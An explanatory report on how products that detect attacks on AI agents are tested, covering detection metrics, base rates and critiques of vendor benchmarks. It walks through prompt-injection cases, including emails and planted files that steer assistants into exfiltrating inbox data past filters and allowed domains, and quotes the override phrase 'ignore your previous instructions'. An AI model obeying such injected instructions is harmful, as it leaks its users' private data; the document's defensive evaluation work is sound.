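# Independent testing of security products that claim to detect attacks on and by AI agents

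## Agent attacks, the products that claim to detect them, and how detection is measured

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans and uses tools, for example to read mail, run code or call another company's API (the interface through which one program uses another). The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a structured request, called a tool call, which the agent software carries out. An attacker who controls some of what the model reads can therefore sometimes control what the software does. Agent security products are programs that their vendors say detect, prevent or limit such attacks.

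The vendors also supply most of the published figures on how well these products work. SecureIQLab, a testing laboratory, wrote in *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026) that claims about "AI firewalls", which filter a model's inputs and outputs, had until then relied on self-reported testing. The laboratory was announcing its own test, so it had a reason to put this strongly.

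Two different problems go by the name of agent attacks. In one, somebody attacks an agent that a company or a private user runs for honest purposes. In the other, the attacker runs the agent and uses it to break into ordinary systems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief of June 2026 from an industry body of AI developers, reserves the term "agentic security" for the first problem, together with accidental harm by agents. Liles (2026), in *The times, they are a-changing*, writes about the second: agents reduce the skill and effort that an attack takes, and defenders have less time between the discovery of a flaw and its use. He concludes that independent product tests matter more than before. (His employer, Cisco, sells security products.)

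Most agent security products address attacks on agents. These products run close to the agent they protect and can inspect what it reads and does. Defenders can't inspect an attacker's agent this way, so they have to rely on the traces it leaves on networks and computers. The two problems overlap because a hijacked agent can attack others, for instance by emailing a malicious link to everyone its user is due to meet.

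### From a poisoned email to a harmful tool call

The most common example of an attack on an agent is indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content that the agent reads steer its actions. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the software-security foundation's list of risks, describes a simple case. A developer builds a personal assistant that summarises incoming mail. The assistant only needs to read messages, but the plugin the developer chose can also send them. An attacker sends the user an email containing instructions for the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to a specified address.

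The agent software fetches the new messages only when the user asks for a summary. It then puts their text into the model's input, beside the developer's instructions and the user's request. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), locates the weakness at this step because current agents generally combine trusted instructions and outside data in one input without clearly separating them. The first thing a product can check is this **incoming content**. Its detector, the part that labels a text or event as malicious or benign, can scan the email before the model receives it.

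If the detector passes the email and the model follows the hidden passage, a product can next check the **model's answer** before anyone acts on it. The product can look for signs that the model has strayed from its task, or for links and images that would send data out when the user's screen displays them.

The agent then makes its **tool calls**. The first searches the inbox, which is normal for a mail assistant. The second sends the results to an outside address. At this stage, a product can compare the call with the user's request, and a request for a summary gives no reason to send anything. Blocking the second call is the last chance to keep the data inside the agent software.

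The message then becomes **outbound traffic**, and a product on the network can check its destination and contents. The **administrative logs** come last, and record which account did what and who changed which settings. In this case they show an authorised assistant sending mail from an authorised account. They matter more when an attacker tampers with the software around the model, as in callback abuse, where the attacker uses code that a gateway or agent framework runs automatically. OWASP says logging can limit the damage but will not prevent the attack.

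Each position gives a partial view. The email reads like business correspondence, the search is routine, and assistants with a sending function do send mail. AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), a June draft from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, an association of security vendors and testers, makes this a general principle: such attacks often look benign at any one step and malicious only when somebody views the steps together. (AMTSO's *Documents* page dates the adopted version to 2 September 2026.)

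Real products have failed at several positions in a row. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that a researcher found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, in February 2024. A phishing email caused the assistant to call a tool by itself, collect sensitive information from the inbox and place it invisibly in a link, which the user still had to click. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack on the same assistant a year later that needed no click, which the firm Aim Security devised and reported privately to Microsoft. A single email passed a classifier built to catch injected instructions because it read like a normal request to a human. The assistant's answer passed a filter that removed outside links because the filter did not recognise one way of writing them. The outgoing request passed a rule that blocked unknown domains because a permitted Microsoft service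 relayed it. The attack therefore passed controls at three of the five positions above. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers, so the case shows that such a chain can work, but not how often attackers try one.

The attack on the mail assistant can also be stopped without detecting it. OWASP's first remedy is a plugin that can only read mail. The Frontier Model Forum makes the broader point that an agent is most exposed when it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside, a combination some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents this particular theft, however well the attacker words the email, but it can make the assistant less useful, since many people want one that answers their mail. The Forum's brief advises against relying on detection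 alone, and a buyer should compare a detector not only with rival detectors but also with removing a permission, which is cheaper.

### Detection, prevention and model refusal

Vendors often write that a product "catches" or "stops" attacks, but catching an attack is different from stopping it. A product detects an attack if it records or reports it, whether or not it also stops it. A product prevents an attack if it stops or materially disrupts the harmful outcome. A product that raises an alarm after the assistant has forwarded the inbox has detected the attack without preventing it. A product can also do the reverse, blocking the outgoing message without reporting it. SecureIQLab penalises this silent blocking in its test because the security team then cannot investigate the incident or connect it with others.

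A third event is model refusal, in which the model declines the malicious instruction without any action by the product. The user is just as safe, but the product contributed nothing, so AMTSO's draft separates refusals from the product's successes.

A product's effect can be much smaller than the share of attacks that fail when it is on. For example, an agent's model might refuse 60 of 100 attacks and carry out 40 with the product off, while only 10 succeed with it on. The vendor could truthfully advertise that 90% of the attacks failed, but the product reduced successes by 75%, from 40 to 10. Calculating that reduction requires the run with the product off, because a product that scans the email before the model reads it will also flag some attacks the model would have refused. That run is part of baseline validation, which checks that the attacks work and normal tasks finish when the product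 is off.

### The rates and their formulas

A detector that labels items can be right in two ways and wrong in two. A malicious item that it flags is a true positive (TP), and one that it passes is a false negative (FN). A benign item that it flags is a false positive (FP), and one that it passes is a true negative (TN). The usual measures are ratios of these four counts:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

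The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate or recall, is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags. Precision is the share of alarms raised by real attacks. All three depend on the detector and the kinds of attacks and benign traffic in the test. Precision also depends on how common attacks are, so a precision figure from a test in which half the items are attacks will not hold in an office where almost none are.

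Many papers combine precision and detection rate in a single number, the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

It inherits the dependence on how common attacks are, and it hides which of the two errors a detector makes.

Most detectors produce a score, often between 0 and 1, rather than a yes or no. The operator sets a threshold above which an item counts as malicious. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The chosen threshold, called the operating point, determines both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. A claim of "99% detection" is almost uninformative without the false-positive rate at the same threshold, because a detector that flags everything detects 100% of attacks.

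To compare detectors across thresholds, researchers plot the detection rate against the false-positive rate in a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign item. It averages over all thresholds, including ones no operator would use. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of detectors for agents, reports AUROC and adds the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, because a product that screens every tool output (the content a tool returns to the agent) processes far more benign outputs than malicious ones. The study sets the 1% threshold using the same benign items it then scores. This favours the detectors, as the paper acknowledges, because a real operator has to choose the threshold before the traffic arrives.

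All these rates also depend on what counts as one item. In indirect prompt injection, the malicious instruction sits inside a document, and *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of detectors' confidence scores, calls for testing it there. Scoring the instruction alone measures something else. For benign items, the false-positive rate depends on whether an item is a single tool output or a whole task. If an agent reads 20 tool outputs during a task and the detector wrongly flags each with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in the task is $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 18%, so a detector that halts the work at every alarm would interrupt nearly one benign task in five.

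The attack success rate belongs to the whole system of model, agent software and product:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{attempts that reach the attacker's goal}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

In CAISI's tests, the agent had a legitimate user task, such as handling mail, and encountered data that tried to divert it to a malicious one. An attack succeeded if the agent completed the malicious task. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tests only detectors and counts an attack as successful if the detector labels it benign. It does not test whether a model would then obey the attack. When all input must pass through the detector, an attack has to evade it to cause harm, but evasion alone is not enough, so the two success rates are not comparable.

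The number of attempts matters as well. CAISI tried five malicious tasks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of October 2024, and the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When it attempted each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

and with $p=0.57$ and $k=25$ that is practically certainty. The measured figure stayed at 80%, so the attacks cannot all have had the same odds: some worked on most attempts and others hardly ever. The model is an old one and the percentages should not be carried over to current agents. The arithmetic still applies wherever an attacker can try again at little cost.

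### The base-rate problem

An office that runs agents at scale might produce 1,000,000 tool outputs a day. If 10 of them are malicious, a detector that flags 95% of malicious outputs and wrongly flags 1% of benign ones would catch an average of 9.5 attacks a day and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Its precision would be about 0.1%, so an investigator would have to review about a thousand alarms, on average, to find one real attack.

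In general, if a share $\pi$ of all items is malicious,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{detection rate}}{\pi \cdot \text{detection rate} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{false-positive rate}}$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, the false-positive rate decides almost everything. Raising detection from 95% to a perfect 100% leaves precision at about 0.1%. Lowering the false-positive rate changes the picture:

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Real attacks flagged a day | Precision |
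|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 9.5 | about 0.1% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9.5 | about 0.9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 9.5 | about 9% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 9.5 | about 49% |

Stefan Axelsson described this base-rate problem for intrusion detection in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the field still had no clear idea of what a low false-alarm rate means. *PromptShield* (2025) presents a prompt-injection detector built with this problem in mind. It argues against treating false alarms and missed attacks as equally important, because most inputs are benign.

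Shire and Kim calculated the effect for two detectors they had trained. The better one reached an F1 score above 0.98 on held-out test data. With 99 benign inputs for each attack, its precision would be 43%. With 999, its precision would be 7%, and the other detector's would be 3.8%. In the office example above, attacks are a hundred times rarer than in this second case.

Low false-positive rates are also hard to prove. The largest benign set in *Passing the Test You Trained On* has 7,504 texts, so a single false alarm is a rate of 0.013%. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 benign items with no false alarms. Those items also have to resemble the buyer's own traffic, or the result does not apply to that buyer.

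Detectors can still be useful. The example assumes ten attacks a day, and an operator can change the precision by screening less. If all ten attacks arrive in 20,000 emails from outside the company, and the product scans only those emails, a false-positive rate of 1% means about 200 false alarms and a precision of about 4.5%. Some alarms also take less time to handle than others. A user can confirm one outgoing message quickly, while another alarm might take an analyst an hour. Sellers who quote a false-positive rate have to state what the product screens and how often, so that buyers can work out how many alarms to expect.

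### Why use alone does not tell a buyer whether a product works

A company that installs a detector soon learns about its false alarms, because people complain when their work stops, but it has no similar way to learn about the attacks the detector misses. In EchoLeak, the victim would have seen what looked like a broken link or image, and the email had told the assistant not to mention it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. The stolen data left from the provider's servers, so the theft might not appear in either the user's browser or the company's monitoring of its own machines.

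Attacks on agents are also harder to investigate afterwards than attacks on ordinary software. *Agent Security RFI* notes that a compromised program typically leaves distinct traces that an analyst can inspect, while an agent's failure may be a subtly wrong output that is hard to tell from a legitimate one. The detector's own record can mislead as well. *Confidently Wrong* focuses on attacks that a detector rates as unlikely to be attacks, because a downstream system will treat that score as strong evidence of safety.

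Public incident counts have the same gap. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners put prompt injection first in OWASP's 2026 list of risks to AI applications, though it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attacks went unnoticed or attackers rarely tried. A company that has run a product for a year without an incident faces the same uncertainty with far less data. To find out which explanation holds for a given product, a tester has to send it a known number of working attacks, mixed with legitimate traffic, and count what it flags.

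## Benchmarks that vendors run on their own products

The vendor is usually the first to test a security product, since it has the product, a collection of attacks and a reason to publish the result. Buyers often see only a one-sentence summary of the result, such as "detects 99% of prompt injections". Buyers can learn very little from that summary, even if it accurately describes the vendor's test.

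### What a claim of 99% detection leaves open

A vendor that advertises a detection rate without identifying the attacks can truthfully report very different numbers for the same product. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026), the developer of the open-source detector prompt-shield (a different project from PromptShield), ran one fixed set of text-matching rules on several public collections. The rules flagged 978 of 1,000 attacks (98%) from LLMail-Inject, a set of entries to a public Microsoft challenge, but 1 of 60 (2%) from a set by the company deepset. Most of the LLMail-Inject entries bluntly order the model to ignore its instructions, which is what the rules look for. The deepset attacks mostly give the same order in other words.

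A buyer can't tell from a product's name exactly what the vendor tested, or where the detector is placed, which determines the steps of an attack it can inspect. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) evaluate their own detector, Gate, and note that the deployed version has had extra training on internal data, so customers may see different figures.

The operating point is also missing. On a set of 12,111 texts, Gate flags 98.9% of attacks and 4.2% of benign items at the threshold that gives its best F1 score. At a stricter threshold, it flags 95.4% of attacks and 1.0% of benign items on the same texts. A vendor who publishes only a detection rate will prefer 98.9%. A stricter threshold can reduce detection much more. *PromptShield* reports that Meta's PromptGuard, a rival to the paper's own detector, flagged 22.8% of attacks at its default threshold, with a false-positive rate of 2.9%.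 At a threshold that lowered the false-positive rate to 1%, it flagged 12.8% of attacks.

A false-positive rate helps only if the vendor also describes the benign items it was measured on. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, has several published false-positive rates, most of which Goehausen and Sousa collected from outside studies. Check Point, which now owns Lakera, gives another for production use in *AI Agent Security Evaluation*, its guide for prospective customers.

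| Benign items | Where the figure comes from | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera's internal benchmark, with the product calibrated per customer | Lakera's marketing, as quoted by Goehausen and Sousa | 0.1–0.2% |
| Customers' production traffic, after calibration | Check Point | below 0.5% |
| deepset's benign texts | Outside study | 0.7% |
| NotInject, harmless texts with words typical of attacks | Outside study | 12.4% |
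| WildGuard's benign prompts | Outside study | 17.4% |
| ILION-Bench, prompts with a role-playing structure | Outside study | 29.5% |

These tests used different versions and settings, so the table isn't a controlled comparison. But the rates differ by a factor of more than a hundred, so no single one can be treated as the product's false-positive rate. The two lowest come from the vendor, though they may well be closer to the rate in a calibrated deployment than the NotInject result is, because NotInject uses texts chosen to resemble attacks.

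### How the choices add up: the DKnownAI comparison

In April 2026 the Beijing company Caizhi Tech published *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compares the company's product, DKnownAI Guard, with AWS Bedrock Guardrails, Azure Content Safety and Lakera Guard. The researchers drew 1,018 texts at random from eight public datasets and labelled each by hand as harmful or benign. They then sent the texts to all four products and counted the verdicts.

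| Product | Harmful texts flagged (of 852) | Detection rate | Benign texts flagged (of 166) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 822 | 96.5% | 16 | 9.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 812 | 95.3% | 21 | 12.7% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 743 | 87.2% | 17 | 10.2% |
| Azure Content Safety | 715 | 83.9% | 24 | 14.5% |

The vendor's product came first on both measures. The company also disclosed the raw counts, the names of the datasets and the rule for turning each product's output into a verdict, so readers can see how each choice affected the result.

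No agent took part in the test, although the paper's title describes it as a test of agent security. The products received texts, so the comparison can measure detection but not prevention. Some of the datasets, such as ToxicQAFinal, contain requests for toxic material rather than attempts to take over an agent. Li and colleagues pool both kinds in one score, so a product could rank high by catching requests for toxic material while missing many injected instructions. They also don't report how many texts came from each dataset. One of the eight, CSSBench, covers attack patterns specific to Chinese. If it supplied a large share of the texts, the test might favor a Beijing company's product over rivals built mainly for English.

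Every text in the eight datasets was originally labelled malicious or harmful. Li and colleagues reviewed each text and used the 166 they judged to pose no real threat as the benign set. Relabelling is reasonable where the original label is wrong, but a company's reviewers are likely to apply the same standard of harm as its product. A rival product built to a different standard is then scored as wrong where the two standards differ. The paper does not report how often reviewers agreed with each other.

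The published counts allow a partial check on the relabelling. Under the original labels all 1,018 texts are harmful, so each product's total is the number of texts it flagged across both groups: 838 for DKnownAI Guard, 833 for Lakera, 760 for AWS and 739 for Azure. The order is the same as under the new labels, so the relabelling did not create DKnownAI Guard's win, though it widened the lead over Lakera from 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points. Every benign item in the test came from the relabelling, so the test contains no ordinary mail or tool output. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these items are borderline cases and that ordinary traffic would cause fewer false alarms, so the 9.6% false-alarm rate does not show how often the product would interrupt office work.

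Whoever runs the benchmark also has to convert the rivals' answers into yes or no. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety filters in Southeast Asian languages, reports that Azure rates harmful content from 0 to 7 and that Lakera gives five levels of confidence. Li and colleagues counted any Azure severity above 0 as a block, the most sensitive setting possible. A higher cut-off would have flagged fewer texts, so this choice doesn't explain Azure's low detection rate, though it may have caused some of its false alarms. For Lakera they counted only the top two levels. Including the third, "likely", might have caught some of the 40 attacks that Lakera missed, but with more false alarms. Because they used only one cut-off per product, readers can't tell which product has the better trade-off between detection and false alarms. In Shire and Kim's own benchmark, two groups of detectors had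 thresholds set in different ways. They declined to compare detection rates between the groups, because a difference might come from the threshold rather than the detector.

Configuration can matter as much as the cut-off. Check Point warns customers not to judge accuracy on its default policy, which it describes as intentionally strict. Li and colleagues don't report which policy or version they used for any rival product. A vendor knows how to set up its own product and has little reason to put as much effort into setting up a competitor's.

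Chance might also explain DKnownAI Guard's ten-text lead over Lakera. DKnownAI Guard missed 30 attacks and Lakera missed 40, but the paper doesn't report how many both missed. If Lakera missed all 30 that DKnownAI Guard missed, the products disagreed on only ten attacks and DKnownAI Guard caught all ten, so chance is a poor explanation. If they missed none in common, they disagreed on 70 attacks, of which DKnownAI Guard caught 40 and Lakera caught 30. Two equally good products would produce a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time. On the benign texts, DKnownAI Guard beat AWS by one text.

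The last choice is what to put in the summary. The abstract gives the two winning percentages and claims the best overall performance, without mentioning that the benign texts came from collections of harmful ones. The paper's interpretation of its evidence is also inconsistent. The discussion attributes the low scores on benign texts to the difficulty of the data "rather than a deficiency in the guardrails themselves", but the conclusion treats Azure's low score as a sign of a common deficiency in such products.

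None of these choices required a false statement. A vendor can also run several comparisons and publish only the one it wins, and some contracts for commissioned tests allow this too. Nothing suggests that Caizhi Tech did this, but readers could not tell from its paper if it had.

### One threshold for every dataset

Goehausen and Sousa try to avoid two of these problems. They criticise published evaluations for tuning the threshold separately on each dataset and for not disclosing the operating point. In their own tests, separate tuning raised Gate's F1 score on BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, from 80.2% at the common threshold to 91.9%. On ILION-Bench it raised the score from 74.6% to 83.6%, although part of that gain came from accepting a false-positive rate of 7.9%.

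Their headline result, an F1 score of 97.4%, therefore uses one threshold for all 16 public benchmarks, set to keep the false-positive rate at or below 1%. The looser threshold would have let them advertise 98.7%, but the stricter one is more useful to a buyer. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) found that the detectors with the best ranking across all thresholds were not always the best at conservative ones, so a good AUROC doesn't show which product is best at a low false-positive rate.

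The 97.4% should be compared with 84.4%, which by the paper's own calculation is what a detector would score by flagging everything, since about 73% of the test texts are attacks. The high share of attacks also raises precision. Gate's 99.6% precision would fall to about 9% with one attack per thousand items.

The choice of attacks matters here too. Goehausen and Sousa open with a hijacked email assistant, a case of indirect prompt injection. The three datasets of indirect prompt injections supply only 12.6% of the texts, and Gate's two lowest scores in the results table were on two of them, BIPIA and ILION-Bench. Those rows are more relevant than the headline score to a buyer who wants to protect an email assistant.

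The testing method also keeps the attacks similar to those in the training data. In five-fold cross-validation, the tester divides the texts into five parts, trains the detector on four and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until every part has been tested. The detector never trains on the exact text it scores, but it has usually trained on others from the same dataset. It may also have been trained on the public datasets earlier, since Goehausen and Sousa consider them almost certain to be in the pretraining data of modern models. As a check, they trained Gate with one dataset left out at a time. Its score on ILION-Bench then fell well below its average.

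They also chose the threshold after seeing the results, by searching for it on the same held-out predictions that produce the headline score. The false-positive rate of 1.0% is therefore the limit they imposed, and the rate on new traffic could be higher. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that the headline threshold came from separate validation data, which doesn't fit this description.

The comparisons with rivals are weaker than the headline suggests. Goehausen and Sousa copied the rivals' figures from other papers, whose samples and product versions differ from theirs, instead of running the products themselves. They then adjusted Gate's threshold to match each rival's false-positive rate. They concede that choosing this threshold on the same texts they then score is "double-dipping" and slightly inflates Gate's result. For rivals other than Lakera, they also leave out a matched comparison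 when the adjustment would lower Gate's score. Their text lists eight first places, three seconds and a third, but omits a fourth place, a fifth and, on BIPIA, a seventh that appear in the table.

They disclose nearly all of this, and a reader can correct for much of it using the notes and tables. But an advertisement would include only the 97.4% figure.

### Outside data in the developer's hands

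A developer can address the suspicion that its test data favors its product by testing on attacks that other people wrote. Munirathinam did this after testing on 80 documents that the project had generated with knowledge of what its detectors measure. In the earlier test, the text-matching rules and two newer detectors together caught all 30 attacks among the documents without a false alarm, for an F1 score of 1.000.

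One of the newer detectors looks for a change of writing style inside a document, since an injected instruction usually has a different writer. In the first set of documents, the attacks were in capitals, surrounded by calm business prose. Munirathinam then generated 50 new documents in which the attacks used the same polite tone as the surrounding text. The same combination of rules and detectors caught 22 of 30 attacks and wrongly flagged 2 of 20 benign documents, and its F1 score fell to 0.815. The style detector by itself scored 0.000. The paper gives this result more weight and presents it as a fall from 1.000, but the 1.000 came from the style detector combined with the rules, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

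The paper also reports what it calls an independent evaluation, on three collections of attacks that had played no part in the design of prompt-shield:

| Collection | Attacks | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Templates by Liu and colleagues | 200 | 64.0% |
| Garak, a vulnerability scanner | 5,968 | 55.2% |
| InjecAgent, poisoned tool outputs | 2,108 | 85.2% |
| All three | 8,276 | 63.0% |

These results are far below the 97.8% that the same rules scored on LLMail-Inject. The breakdown by type of attack explains most of the gap. The rules caught about 92% of explicit orders to override instructions and about 99% of attempts to extract data, but only about 37% of the subtler indirect injections, which read like ordinary requests. The 63.0% total mostly reflects performance on Garak, which supplied nearly three quarters of the attacks, so a different mix of attacks would have given a different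 total for the same software.

However, only the attacks were independent. The developer chose the collections, assembled the 200 attacks from published templates, ran the software and decided which parts to switch on. Munirathinam disabled the two newer detectors and a machine-learning classifier, partly to keep the run exactly repeatable and partly because the newer detectors were not built for these attacks. The figures therefore cover only the rules, not the product as users install it. There is also almost no information on false alarms. The run with the Liu templates included eight clean prompts, and the rules flagged none of them.

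A poor result that a developer publishes about its own software is easier to believe than a good one, because the developer has less reason to invent it. That reasoning is weaker here, because the paper exists to promote the newer detectors and a low score for the old rules helps make the case for them.

### Claims that cover a model and its safeguards together

AI developers publish similar figures for their models' resistance to injection, but these are harder to interpret because the results depend on both the model and the product around it. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios when a feature called Auto Mode was on. Auto Mode scans incoming data for hidden instructions before the model reads it and blocks dangerous actions. Without it, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time.

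The 3.7% figure for Opus 5 without safeguards is the baseline that the DKnownAI comparison lacks. The model alone resisted more than 96% of the attacks, and the safeguards stopped the rest. The ranking of models also depends on this baseline, because without the safeguards the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5, with 0.93% of attacks succeeding. For a customer who uses Opus 5 through other software, without Auto Mode, 3.7% is the relevant starting point for estimating risk.

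A result of zero successful attacks can also apply to only one kind of task. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, rising to 78.6% with repeated attempts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the technical report published with that model, also separates coding from computer use, a distinction that is lost when only the coding result is quoted.

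Other companies can test such products, and they have the opposite incentive. Days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an assistant that works with a user's local files, the security firm PromptArmor found a way to steal private data through it. According to VentureBeat, a user connects Cowork to a folder where an attacker has planted a file disguised as a harmless document. Hidden instructions in the file make Cowork send the data out through Anthropic's API domain, which the sandbox permits. The attack worked with Claude Haiku and with Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time.

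One working attack refutes a claim that a product cannot leak data, and the vendor can check the attack by repeating its steps. It does not show how often such attacks succeed, because the finder publishes only the attempt that worked. A security firm also gains publicity from attacking a well-known product. Its demonstration is credible if others can reproduce it, but a failure rate it calculated for a competitor would need the same scrutiny as the DKnownAI table.

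### What vendor benchmarks can support

Speed is one good reason for vendors to test their own products, because detectors change often and an outside laboratory can't examine every release. Munirathinam's tests on six datasets take about four minutes, and anyone can repeat them with published commands. Goehausen and Sousa run their checks at every release and promise to revise their paper when the model changes.

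Vendor benchmarks are well suited to regression testing, in which a developer runs the same test before and after a change to see what improved and what broke. When Munirathinam added a detector that recognises reworded attacks, the number of attacks caught in the deepset collection rose from 1 to 14 of 60, and the number of false alarms on NotInject rose from 3 to 13 of 339. Because the data, the labels and the threshold stayed the same, only the change in the software can explain the difference. A vendor's own benchmark can therefore support the claim that a new version catches more reworded attacks than the last one, with a stated increase in false alarms. That claim becomes weaker as the developer keeps tuning against the same texts, so the developer also needs new ones.

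Vendors also see traffic that outsiders don't. Public sets of benign examples are small and often artificial, while a vendor with many customers can see how its detector performs on real mail and tool outputs. Check Point's false positive rate of under 0.5% could therefore be more informative than any public benchmark, but it was published without the number of items, the threshold or an explanation of how false alarms were identified. With those details, it would be good evidence about false positives, though not about missed attacks.

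A vendor's benchmark can also disclose the limits of the product or the test. Goehausen and Sousa list what they did not test, including attackers who adapt to the detector, instructions stored in an agent's memory and very long documents. Munirathinam reports that the rules caught none of Garak's attempts to elicit toxic text, which the project considers outside the job of an input filter. Buyers can act on such statements without trusting the vendor's favourable numbers. They can't use a vendor's benchmark to rank the product against competitors or to determine its detection rate on their own systems.

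Buyers can run a trial to get that rate, and vendors offer to help. Check Point advises buyers to configure the product first, include benign traffic and distrust results from a handful of examples, which is mostly sound advice. The company also supplies evaluation frameworks, recommends policies and calibrates the product, and it expects new detection features to arrive during the trial. If the vendor sees which attacks got through and then ships an update, a second run on the same attacks will mainly show that it fixed those cases. A buyer can avoid this by withholding some attacks and benign traffic from the vendor until the configuration is final, then running them once.

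## Researchers' tests of released detectors

Some developers release their detectors publicly, so independent researchers can test them without the vendor's help. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (October 2026), Zhuowen Liu of the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology examined whether a detector's score on a public benchmark predicts how it behaves inside an agent. The study covers fifteen detectors, from classifiers of 2023 to models built for agents in 2026. It also covers two "judges", general-purpose language models that receive the user's request and one tool output, then answer whether the output is an attempt to steer the assistant beyond that request. One agent benchmark was a fair guide to another for false alarms on tool outputs, but benchmarks were a poor guide to detection.

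### How the test data were made

AgentDojo gives an agent tasks in four simulated settings (banking, travel, Slack messaging and an office workspace) and plants malicious tasks in the data the agent reads. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) explains that the benchmark checks the agent's tool calls and the final state of the simulated environment to determine whether an attack worked. τ-bench simulates customer-service agents for a retailer and an airline, and contains no attacks. BIPIA hides attack instructions in emails, tables and answers to programming questions, and involves no agent.

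AgentDojo and τ-bench include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu executed those calls without any model and recorded what the tools returned. The data contained no attacks, so every output was known to be benign without anyone having to judge it. This produced 339 benign outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks.

Liu planted attacks in the data and ran the same calls again to get injected outputs. An output counted as injected if it differed from the clean run's output. Liu had first searched the outputs for the attack text, but AgentDojo breaks long text into new lines, so the search missed one attack entirely and labelled every output containing it as benign. Correct alarms on those outputs would have counted as false ones.

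The AgentDojo attacks were the benchmark's own explicit commands to the model, such as "ignore your previous instructions". For τ-bench, Liu took instructions from InjecAgent, a separate collection of attacks, and added them to product names, because an outside seller could write those. For BIPIA, the benign items were the benchmark's own documents without inserted attacks.

### False alarms on tool outputs

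A detector inside an agent typically screens every tool output. When it flags one, the software either withholds the output or stops the task. Liu therefore counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of the task's benign outputs. The table shows seven of the fifteen detectors, with false alarms at each detector's default threshold and detection rates at a threshold that gives 1% false positives on the same benchmark.

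| Detector | AgentDojo: benign outputs flagged | AgentDojo: tasks blocked | τ-bench: benign outputs flagged | AgentDojo: attacks detected | τ-bench: attacks detected | BIPIA: attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
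| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

The flagged outputs contain no instructions. PIGuard gave its maximum score, 1.00, to a message that read "Password updated." ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo outputs but 1.2% of business emails, so results on ordinary prose don't reveal this problem.

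Much of the false-alarm problem comes from the format of tool outputs. Tools return records in which each value has a field name, unlike the prose used to train the detectors. When Liu removed the field names from the AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate at the default threshold hardly changed. (The 20.0% is lower than the table's 29.5% because it covers only the outputs that no attack could reach.) Sheltron lets users label the source of a text. Labeling the τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut its false-positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%, so a customer who mislabels the source could think the product is useless.

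To compare rankings, Liu used Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at every pair of detectors and asks whether two benchmarks put them in the same order:

$$\text{rank correlation} = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

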